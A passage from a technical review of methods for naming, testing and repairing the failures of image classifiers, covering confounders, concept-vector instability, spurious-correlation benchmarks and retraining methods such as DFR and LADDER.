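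The written explanations were less dependable. For one slice of dog images, the language model wrongly attributed the errors to the detector mistaking towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. Most explanations of the individual errors had correctly noted that the detector found only part of the dog, and mentioned the towels as surroundings. The language model seems to have introduced the mistake when it combined these explanations into one summary. Two of the experts also found that explanations could be superficial.

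To test whether snow made cars harder to detect, one expert used *VISLIX* to search for cars in snowy weather and moved a slider until the slice contained five false alarms and eight missed cars. VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies that it counted only three correct detections alongside those errors. The detector found about 78% of cars across the whole validation set.

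The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but the search covered only the detector's errors. A correct detection could enter the slice only if it lay very close to one of those errors in the embedding, so a car that the detector easily found in the snow might never have been counted. Snow may well cause trouble for the detector, but to find out how much, the expert would have to start from all the snowy photos in the validation set and count every car in them.

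## Is the named concept the cause of the errors?

A developer can confirm that a classifier does worse on new images containing a named concept and still be wrong that the concept causes the errors. The cause may be something else that usually appears with the concept, and that will also appear in the new images.

### Snow and small objects

Suppose a classifier gets 50% of small objects and 95% of large ones right, and snow has no effect on it. Photographers often stand further back in the snow, so objects are small in 80% of the snow photos and 20% of the others. The accuracies are then

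snow: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%

no snow: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 95% = 86%.

The 27-point gap is real, and it will reappear in every new sample with the same mix of sizes. But size is a confounder, because it is correlated with snow and also affects accuracy. If half of the photos show snow, 41 of every 55 errors are on photos with snow, so someone who looks through the errors will probably blame the snow.

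Comparing photos of the same size exposes the mistake:

| Objects | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 50% |
| Large | 95% | 95% |
| All | 59% | 86% |

This comparison works only if someone has thought to record the objects' size and the data include some large objects in snow. The result also depends on what the developer holds constant. If drifts cover half of an object, the snow makes the visible part small, so comparing only photos with equally large visible parts would hide a real effect of snow.

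Editing the photos can test whether snow causes the errors, even if no one has thought of object size as another possible cause. A developer replaces the snow with grass, leaves the object unchanged, and runs the classifier again. Accuracy is 59% before and after the edit, so the snow did not cause the errors. The test's weakness is that the editing tool may change more than the snow.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines a concept's effect by this kind of intervention. Applied to accuracy, the definition is

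effect = P(correct | do(snow)) − P(correct | do(no snow)),

where "do" means that someone sets the property and leaves everything else as it was. In the example, the effect is zero, although the ordinary difference, P(correct | snow) − P(correct | no snow), is −27 points. The paper calculates exact effects only where the experimenters control how the images are made. For other images it uses a generative model as an approximation, which it checks against the exact values in controlled settings.

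### Patients too ill to stand

For chest X-rays, the failure direction revealed a difference in front-to-back position. Jain and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on this position to judge whether the patient is healthy. But the position is also correlated with how ill the patient is, so it is uncertain whether the position itself causes the errors.

*Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* (2021) found the same pattern in a different network. Of the attributes examined with a decision tree, the direction of the film was most strongly associated with the network's errors. Front-to-back films varied much more in appearance, and their use correlated strongly with the patient being in intensive care. But some films in the standard position were also extremely hard to classify, and human annotators had error rates of 52%, 81% and 95% on those in the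 indeterminate category.

*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) measured how strongly patient position is associated with disease labels in 112,104 films from ChestX-ray14. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high on front-to-back films as on back-to-front films, and the odds of a label for effusion were 1.66 times as high. This is probably partly because sicker patients are more often imaged front to back, but position also changes the picture directly. The heart looks larger on a front-to-back film because it is farther from the detector, and when a patient lies down, fluid can spread out behind the lung and look like a general haze.

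Jain's team studied errors on films labelled free of effusion. If front-to-back films without effusion also show more consolidation, the network may be misclassifying consolidation as effusion. A developer could check this by comparing error rates among films with no abnormal label. That comparison would not control for severity of illness, which the dataset does not record. Yayan concludes that separating the effect of position from that of illness would ideally require films of the same patients in both positions.

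*Evaluating the impact of view position in X-ray imaging* trains separate networks for the two view positions and reports better results than earlier work, including a 4.06% higher score for pneumonia. But its method also sharpens the images and adds an attention mechanism, so the gain can't be attributed to view position alone.

Where hospitals have recorded the likely confounders, matching can be very revealing. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested a hip fracture detector on sets of about 400 films, half of them with a fracture. They chose the films without a fracture so that the two halves became more and more alike:

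| How the team chose the films without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all recorded patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The hospital variables included the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Once Badgeley's team balanced these as well, the detector did no better than chance, so it had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures and how the hospital handles them. Matching does not always lower a detector's score. When the team applied the same procedure to another group's fracture detector, with fewer variables to match on, the AUC stayed at 0.99.

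### When the cause is not on the list

A method that uses a caption list or concept bank can name only the concepts in it. In the snow example, if no caption mentioned size, the method would return "a photo of a dog in the snow", and the images closest to that caption would indeed be harder to classify.

Adding "a small dog" to the list may not be enough, because the embedding has to represent size in a usable way. In the PUG renderings, changing the background moved the embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but changing the size did not. A method that looks for a single direction is therefore better suited to finding the snow than the dog's size.

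Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* how much an explanation depends on the labelled photos used to produce it. They used several methods to explain one network, a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene, and applied each method twice, once with photos and labels from the ADE20k dataset and once with those from the Pascal dataset. One simple method predicts the network's answer from the labelled concepts. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals and ice rinks with ADE20k, and by playthings and roads with Pascal. With Pascal, its explanation of "cornfield" included dogs, which appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photos and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

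The network was the same each time, so the differences came from the photos and their labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using photos similar to the network's training data. This should remove oddities such as the dogs, but it can't remove a confounder that is also in the training data.

They also questioned whether a network uses concepts the way an explanation suggests. One method explained "bathroom" by toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. These were all harder to learn from a network's embeddings than "bathroom" itself, so it seems unlikely that the network recognises a toilet and then infers a bathroom. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a network could combine several weak signs into a reliable answer.

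A longer list of concepts is not a simple solution, because people may find the concepts harder to recognise. In a study with 125 online participants, people recognised 72% of the concepts present in a photo when the explanation used 8 concepts, but 57% when it used 32. Lee and colleagues describe finding a complete set of concepts, meaning one sufficient for the task, as a well-known challenge in the field.

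### One name, several vectors

Even if the right name is on the list, its vector may change with the photos used to learn it, the random sample or the layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues learned vectors for 32 concepts from ADE20k and again from Pascal. Most of the vectors recognised their concept well within their own dataset, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, so the two were nearly perpendicular on average.

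The random photos that TCAV contrasts with the concept add variation between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild assumptions that the variance of a concept activation vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random photos. They confirmed this on several kinds of network, including vision transformers and CLIP.

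The TCAV score behaves differently, because it counts only whether each picture's sensitivity is positive. If 40 of 200 zebra photos have a sensitivity very close to zero and a tiny change in the vector flips all 40 signs, the score can drop from 0.70 to 0.50, from an apparent effect of stripes to none. Using more random photos per run often doesn't fix this, but averaging the scores of *s* independent runs does, because it divides the variance by *s*. Kim and colleagues already averaged many runs in the original method, so this problem mainly affects users who run TCAV only once instead of following that procedure.

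Averaging does not help with differences between layers. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examined a ResNet-50 in which the vector for stripes detected striped images with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. TCAV indicated that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely at one late layer, but showed no such influence at earlier layers.

To measure how common such conflicts are, they compared each layer's score with the average score of random vectors. If *p* is the share of layers above that baseline, the consistency is

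|2(*p* − 0.5)|,

which is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. The average was 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. In 14% of cases, however, it was 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. Nicolson's team suspects that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, so a conflict need not mean that either result is wrong. It does mean that "the network relies on stripes" is too simple a summary, and that a developer who tests one layer won't notice. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, ran into the same problem with a vector for dogs. At most layers it raised the scores of dog breeds more than those of other classes, but at several late layers it showed no clear effect.

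### Red triangles

A stable concept vector can still represent more than the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, and they studied it by training networks on three versions of a dataset of simple shapes. In the first, colour and shape were unrelated. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became almost identical.

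In the version of the dataset where only triangles could be red, TCAV indicated that red made the label "striped triangle" more likely, although the label has nothing to do with colour. The network had found all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images, whatever their colour, and Nicolson's team concludes that it probably did not use red. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the perfect score shows only that the network doesn't need red. Every red object in this version is a triangle, so the network could still treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. Testing it on a red striped square would show whether it does.

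Nicolson's team found a more worrying case in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random skin photos as the contrast, the vectors for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. When the team instead used photos in which a doctor had marked the concept as absent, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. But vectors with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now often each other's closest match, probably because they shared the same contrast photos. The TCAV scores still looked plausible, since many agreed across layers and they linked irregular features to cancer, as a dermatologist would expect, but the team judged them uninterpretable.

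Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how widespread the problem is in a ResNet-50, using 148 concepts. For "horse", the procedure was:

1. Train a linear classifier to separate 50 photos with a horse from 50 without one.
2. Run it on further photos without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a second classifier to separate these false alarms from other photos without horses.
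4. Test both classifiers on new photos with and without horses.

The second classifier's training data included no horses. Across all the concepts, such classifiers still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal ones and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a vector captures its concept. Some of the overlap may be harmless, since a cow that the first classifier mislabels has legs and a hide, as a horse does. But some clearly comes from the surroundings. The vector for "car" also responded to roads and vegetation, so an explanation that attributes an error to cars may instead reflect the presence of a road.

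Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found two partial remedies. Their vectors matched the concepts better when they gave a feature the same weight everywhere in the image, and when they trained with outlines showing where the object was. With outlines, the vector for "car" responded to shiny metal instead of roads. This is closer to the concept of a car, but the vector might also respond to other shiny metal objects, such as kettles.

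They also tried subtracting the unwanted part. If *v* is the normal vector and *u* the one learned from false alarms, both of length 1, the corrected vector is

*v* − (*u* · *v*)*u*,

which is perpendicular to *u*. For "car", this made the road and vegetation much less prominent. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) likewise makes the vectors of correlated concepts perpendicular after the network has been trained. Such corrections need some images in which the concepts come apart. When every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red, nothing in the data determines which vector should be called "red".

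### A shortcut that nobody suspects

The methods above start from a concept that somebody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations can also reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't suspect. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for a single class. The tasks included estimating bone age from hand X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

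Each network was tested for reliance on its planted signal by adding the signal to images the network had assigned to other classes, then measuring how often its answer switched to the class associated with that signal. A network counted as relying on the signal if its answer switched more than 85% of the time. A sound network, used as a control, had to switch less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

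When the team tested TCAV with the planted signal as a concept, the method detected the tag and the stripes but had difficulty detecting the blur. They then tested only the ordinary medical concepts, as a user who didn't know about the signal would. The scores of the faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. The test compared few concepts, so it could have missed a small difference, but a user would probably miss it too.

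Two hundred people then judged networks that recognise dog breeds. Each saw one kind of explanation, or only the network's answers, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend the network. The team warned some participants about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | No warning: sound network | No warning: faulty network | Warning: sound network | Warning: faulty network |
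|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty network, and only when warned. But the warning lowered that group's median rating by one point for both the faulty and the sound network, so the difference between them stayed the same. The warning may simply have made people stricter. A developer with a single network also has no sound version to compare it with, so a middling rating of 3 is unlikely to prompt a search for the problem.

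In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations do contain the missing information, even if people can't see it. They trained 100 networks with a planted signal and 100 without, all on images of simple shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart from their explanations alone, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each. It was right 72 to 83% of the time from heatmaps, depending on the signal, and 71 to 74% from extracted concepts. With extracted concepts from images that lacked the signal and came from unaffected classes, it was still right 58 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

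Explanations can therefore reveal something about unknown shortcuts, but this result is of little use to a developer. The additional classifier learned from 140 networks already sorted into faulty and sound, all with the same planted signal, and anyone who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for.

### Interventions, controls and agreement

Defenders of naming methods can point out that a controlled experiment can detect these problems. 3DB changed only the liquid in the mug, so neither a confounder nor an entangled vector could explain the change in the classifier's predictions. A name from a caption list or a concept bank can be a useful hypothesis for such a test even if it turns out to be wrong.

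Intervening inside the network gives weaker evidence that the named concept causes the errors. Adding a "horse" vector to an embedding also adds anything else the vector encodes, such as grass. Conceptual counterfactuals have the same problem, because a correction may work because of the grass even though the explanation given is "horse".

Control networks, like the one in Abid and colleagues' animal test, help expose methods that report the same fault in every network. In Adebayo's experiments, heatmaps often highlighted the planted signal even in networks that didn't use it, while TCAV was less prone to such false alarms. So if a developer tests for a hospital tag and TCAV flags it, that is stronger evidence than a bright patch on a heatmap.

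Agreement between methods is weaker support than it appears. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed a vector for "dog" in several ways, and the TCAV scores were strongly correlated across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Moving along any of the vectors raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes, so the vectors capture something about dogs. But they all came from the same photos, and when Ramaswamy's team changed the photos, the agreement largely disappeared.

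A clustering tool, a failure direction and a concept bank could all link the errors to snow, even if the objects' small size causes them, because all three rely on photos in which snow and small objects go together. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons. Comparing snowy and snow-free photos with objects of the same size could mislead if there is another confounder, and editing out the snow could mislead if the editor alters the object. If both tests show no effect of snow, the developer has good reason to look for another cause.

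## Does naming a failure lead to a better repair?

A developer who has named a weakness can use the name to repair the classifier in several ways:

- Collect or generate training images that fit the description.
- Give the weak group more weight in training, so that each mistake on it counts for more.
- Retrain only the last layer, the part of the network that turns the final embedding into class scores, on images in which the named concept and the label are unrelated.
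- Remove the concept's direction from the embedding, so that the last layer can't use it.

Sceptics reply that some training methods need only the errors, not names for them. Naming a failure therefore helps repair only as far as it improves on the results of those methods.

### Why average accuracy can hide a failed repair

Researchers often test repairs on Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. They divide the images into groups by label and background, and score a repair by

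worst-group accuracy = the lowest value of P(correct | *g*) over all groups *g*.

In *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), a normally trained network had these accuracies:

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

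The group sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). That paper lists them in an order that would make most of the birds waterbirds. The order here instead matches the 23% share of waterbirds that Liu and colleagues report.

The average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, is 97.3%. Classifying every waterbird on land correctly would raise it by only 0.3 points. A repair that did nothing for those birds but correctly classified another half a percent of the landbirds on land would raise it slightly more.

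A successful repair can lower average accuracy. Liu and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell to 93.3%.

### Training twice

That method, also called Just Train Twice, needs no group labels for the training images:

1. Train a network normally, but stop early, before it can memorise the rare images.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong. Call this error set *E*.
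3. Train a new network, counting every image in *E* λ times.

The second network minimises

λ Σ *ℓᵢ* (images in *E*) + Σ *ℓᵢ* (all other images),

where *ℓᵢ* is the loss on image *i*. Liu and colleagues compared it with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which needs a group label for every training image and minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. The second task below is to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where only about 1% of the photos show blond men.

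| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Over these two tasks and two with text, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between normal training and group DRO.

The error set on Waterbirds included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. The paper's figures imply that slightly more than half of the set showed waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. The team suspects that the network found these images hard because waterbirds of any kind are scarce in the training data. When the team removed the images of waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. A developer who had named the problem "birds on the wrong background" and given extra weight only to those birds might have missed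 the gain from including waterbirds on water.

Another test supports naming. When the team replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86%. The choice of which groups get extra weight therefore matters far more than the choice of individual images, and a correct name lets a developer identify a group.

Just Train Twice also depends on group labels, though less obviously, because Liu and colleagues chose λ and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on a group-labeled validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Few labels are needed, but someone has to know what to label, which on Waterbirds is the background. There, 119 validation images were enough, although half that number gave only 76.0% worst-group accuracy.

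The method also needs a network that makes enough errors. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, left the method out of one comparison because the first network's error rate was only about 3%, too low for the reweighted training to converge.

### A new last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a network that misclassifies waterbirds on land has often learned to recognise the birds anyway. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Evidently the embedding holds the information about the bird, and the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

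Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), keeps the network but replaces its last layer. They take equal numbers of held-out images from every group and fit the new layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. They do this ten times with different balanced samples and average the results. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, close to group DRO on both. DFR used group labels only for the validation images.

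Nobody can balance the backgrounds for DFR without knowing that the background matters, so DFR relies on naming the failure, even though many comparisons treat the two as rivals. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later variant by Qiu and others that reduces the need for group labels. It gives more weight to held-out images with a high loss instead of requiring a balanced set.

A new last layer can only reweight what the network has already learned. To make an ImageNet network rely less on texture, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures with altered textures. On test images whose shape and texture disagreed, the share that the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Retraining the layer on a mixture of altered and ordinary pictures gave a shape share of 30.6% and an accuracy of 74.5%.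 Training a whole network on the altered pictures gave a much higher shape share, 81.4%, and an accuracy of 60.3%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical images. They found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but that the repaired network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### LADDER

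The most thorough attempt to turn names into repairs is *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024). It starts from captions or radiology reports and works on one class at a time:

1. Learn a linear map from the classifier's own embedding to a joint image-text embedding.
2. Subtract the average mapped embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences that best match the difference. They describe what the classifier's successes have and its failures lack.
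3. Give the sentences to a language model, which proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes five test phrases for each.
4. Score every image by its similarity to the phrases. If the error rate on low-scoring images is at least 10% above the rate for the class, treat them as an error slice.
5. For each attribute, use the scores to label held-out images as having it or lacking it, draw a balanced set, and retrain the last layer as in DFR. A new image goes to the last layer whose attribute it matches best.

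The second step gives nearly the same direction as Bias-to-Text, with the sign reversed. LADDER differs mainly in starting from the classifier's own embedding. It trains a separate last layer for each attribute, so it can address several weaknesses without anyone knowing in advance how many there are.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER on more than 200 classifiers and six datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, photos of cats and dogs, ChestX-ray14, and two collections of mammograms. Using the language models cost about $28 in total. LADDER's hypotheses for collapsed lungs included chest tubes and the size of the collapse. Its hypotheses for landbirds included a bamboo forest, the colour yellow and a bird in flight. Only the bamboo forest describes the planted background, but this kind of repair can still work when some of the names are wrong, as long as several others are right.

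These are the worst-group accuracies on five of the datasets. RSNA and VinDr are the mammogram datasets, where the suspected shortcut is calcification (small calcium deposits in the breast).

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | ChestX-ray14 | RSNA | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 69.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.5% | 87.2% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 66.1% |
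| Group DRO | 87.1% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
| DFR | 88.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| LADDER | 91.4% | 88.9% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 82.5% |

LADDER's lead over DFR ranges from 1.8 points on CelebA to 14.4 on VinDr. The 21.1% gain the paper reports for VinDr is relative to DFR's score.

The medical gains are hard to interpret because "worst group" in these datasets means only the ill patients whose images lack the shortcut, such as people with a collapsed lung and no drain. A network that calls more images abnormal will do better on this group, even if it raises more false alarms. On VinDr, worst-group accuracy was 37 points higher than with normal training, while the AUC slipped from 0.869 to 0.862. The AUC doesn't depend on the network's threshold for calling an image abnormal, so a good part of the gain may come from a shift in that threshold. A developer could achieve some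 of the same gain by adjusting the threshold directly.

Whether LADDER beats DFR on Waterbirds depends on whose DFR results we use. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 92.9% for DFR, which is higher than LADDER's 91.4%, though they started from a differently trained network. LADDER had a clearer advantage when Ghosh's team repaired a vision transformer, reaching 84.5% compared with 76.2% for DFR.

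### How much a correct name adds

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) compares, in one table, repairs that use named failures with repairs that don't. To find names without any photos, DEXTER adjusts a prompt until Stable Diffusion produces images that the classifier confidently assigns to a class, then takes the words from that prompt. CLIP sorts the real images by those words, and group DRO retrains the classifier on the resulting groups. The table also includes Correct-n-Contrast, which picks out likely minority images much as Just Train Twice does, but uses them to train embeddings that depend less on the misleading feature.

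| Method | Basis of the repair | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Early errors | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Early errors | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Bias-to-Text | Discovered keywords | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| DEXTER | Discovered words | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| LADDER | Language model's hypotheses | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Group DRO | True group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

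The methods that use names beat Just Train Twice by about 7 to 10 points, but they beat Correct-n-Contrast by only 0.4 to 3.9. Correct-n-Contrast gains 26 points over normal training on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, so most of the improvement is possible without a name. The methods that use names also do about as well as group DRO with true group labels, which makes sense because the names are used here to supply group labels without anyone having to label each image.

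The methods differ in how they retrain the network as well as in how they find the groups, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the groups. Ghosh and colleagues ran a fairer test by applying LADDER's repair to the groups found by Domino, FACTS and LADDER. LADDER's groups gave the highest worst-group accuracy. So better groups do lead to better repairs, but this doesn't show that the groups were better because they had names.

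Newer results are mixed. *UNBOX* (2026) finds its words using only the classifier's output probabilities, yet it reached 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA after retraining. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses no group annotations, but on the same two datasets it beat several methods that do. It also improved on the best earlier methods without group labels by 0.7 to 4.7 points across four benchmarks.

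Benchmark tables probably understate how much naming a failure helps, because the methods listed as working without a name often benefit from one. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this field use group-labelled data to choose their settings. On a new problem where nobody has guessed the shortcut, Just Train Twice would have to be tuned on average accuracy, which lowered its worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Without a name, a developer also can't measure accuracy on the weak group to check whether the repair worked.

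The tables also make names look more useful than they are, because Waterbirds and CelebA each have one well-known shortcut that a word or two can describe, such as "water" or "man". A weakness that combines glare, distance and an odd camera angle would be much harder to put into words, but the images it affects would still appear in an error set.

### Repairing groups that have no description

*Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) repairs errors that it has grouped but not described. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Defuse changes the codes of training images slightly, rebuilds the images, keeps those that the classifier gets wrong, and clusters their codes. People look at ten generated images from each cluster. If the classifier is wrong about more than half, they give the whole cluster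 one correct label, such as "50 km/h sign". Defuse then generates 256 training images per cluster and fine-tunes the classifier by minimising

loss on the original data + λ · loss on the error regions.

| Classifier | Test accuracy, before and after | Accuracy on error regions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.3% → 99.1% | 29.1% → 96.4% |
| House numbers | 93.2% → 92.8% | 31.2% → 99.9% |
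| Traffic signs | 98.7% → 97.7% | 27.8% → 85.6% |

Grouping the errors helped a great deal. When the team fine-tuned on individually labelled errors instead, accuracy on the regions reached only 58.3% for digits and 65.4% for house numbers.

But the images used to measure the repair came from the same clusters as those used to make it, and the settings kept the images in each cluster very similar. The high scores show that the classifier learned those clusters, not that it improved on real photos. Annotators also agreed less about the images in the error regions, so some of them may have been ambiguous rather than misclassified. On the traffic-sign test set of 6,315 real photos, accuracy fell by one point, which means roughly 145 errors instead of 82. The paper regards the effect on test accuracy as minor.

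### Fixing one shortcut and feeding another

A repair aimed at one concept can make a classifier rely more on a different one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using UrbanCars, a dataset of cars sorted by body type. In the 8,000 training images, the background and a second object in the scene both correlate with the car's type. If a developer balances only the backgrounds, the second object still predicts the label, and the network has one fewer easy clue to use. They found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other.

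The same problem appeared in ordinary photos. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports that nearly every modern vision model it tested uses watermarks as a shortcut on ImageNet. Few developers would think to check for watermarks after fixing a background problem. Even methods designed to combat shortcuts struggled when there were several.

Li's team also developed a repair for several shortcuts at once, but the developer has to know them in advance. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with LADDER, which doesn't need that knowledge. They give the drop in accuracy when the background, the object or both are unusual for the type of car. If those drops are measured from the mean accuracy, the accuracies are:

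| Method | Mean | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.4% | 81.1% | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Li's method | 95.2% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| LADDER | 92.2% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.4% |

LADDER has the smallest drops, which the paper presents as a success, but it is less accurate than Li's method in every column. This is still a good result for a method that had to find both shortcuts itself. The last column shows why a developer should test combinations of oddities. The normally trained network performs fairly well with either oddity alone but fails when they occur together.

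Some repairs improve accuracy on the images a classifier used to get wrong but reduce it on others. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that a rival method, SelecMix, had the highest accuracy on images that break the planted correlation in three datasets, including Waterbirds, but lost substantial accuracy on images that follow it. A developer who measured only the group named in the failure hypothesis would have missed that loss.

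### Removing a concept direction

If a classifier relies on water, the most direct repair is to delete "water" from its embedding. For an embedding *z* and a concept vector *v* of length 1, the corrected embedding is

*z* − (*v* · *z*)*v*,

which has no component left along *v*. This works well only if *v* represents water and nothing else. Suppose the first coordinate stands for water and the second for the shape of a waterbird. Because the two usually occur together, the learned vector is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). A waterbird on land, at (0, 1), then moves to (−0.48, 0.64). It has lost over a third of its bird signal, although there was no water in the picture.

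*UNMASK* measured such a side effect in text classifiers. It applied LEACE, a more refined method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, to the language model BERT. The task was to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether the second follows from the first. LEACE lowered ordinary accuracy by about 15 points, and retraining only the last layer (DFR) lowered it by 3.4 points. Neither made the model more robust. DFR had the best worst-group accuracy on another task, recognising toxic comments, so the ranking of repairs depends on the task. These results may not carry over to images, but removing a direction from an image classifier has the same risk of removing useful information.

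*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks an image classifier's embedding into concepts and counteracts bias while the classifier runs, without retraining it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. The method needs no group labels, but these accuracies are far below the roughly 90% that retraining can achieve.

### The price of a wrong name

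A simple budget shows how much money a wrong name can waste. The mug classifier described earlier gets 60% of photos right when the mug's interior is visible and 95% otherwise. The interior is visible in a tenth of all mug photos. The developer has $5,000 for new training photos, which cost $5 each, including labels. Suppose 60% of photos of mugs of coffee show the interior, and wooden tables have nothing to do with the errors.

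| What the developer asks for | Photos with the interior visible, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Mugs whose interior is visible | 1,000 |
| Mugs of coffee | 600 |
| Mugs on wooden tables | 100 |
| Any mugs | 100 |

The wrong name, "wooden tables", wastes most of the money, but it does no worse than having no name. Testing the name first is much cheaper. For $200, the developer can buy 40 photos that fit the description and run the classifier on them. The developer should expect about 16 errors on photos of visible interiors, but only three or four on photos of wooden tables.

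In the user study by Johnson and colleagues, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's slices held up. At that rate, a developer who trusts the first name gets, on average,

0.73 × 1,000 + 0.27 × 100 = 757 useful photos.

If the tests are always correct, a developer who tests names until one passes uses about 55 photos on tests and has 945 left for the right group. With hypotheses from unsorted errors, of which 35% held up, the right group gets 415 photos without testing and 886 with it. Testing a name therefore matters more than the quality of the tool that suggested it.

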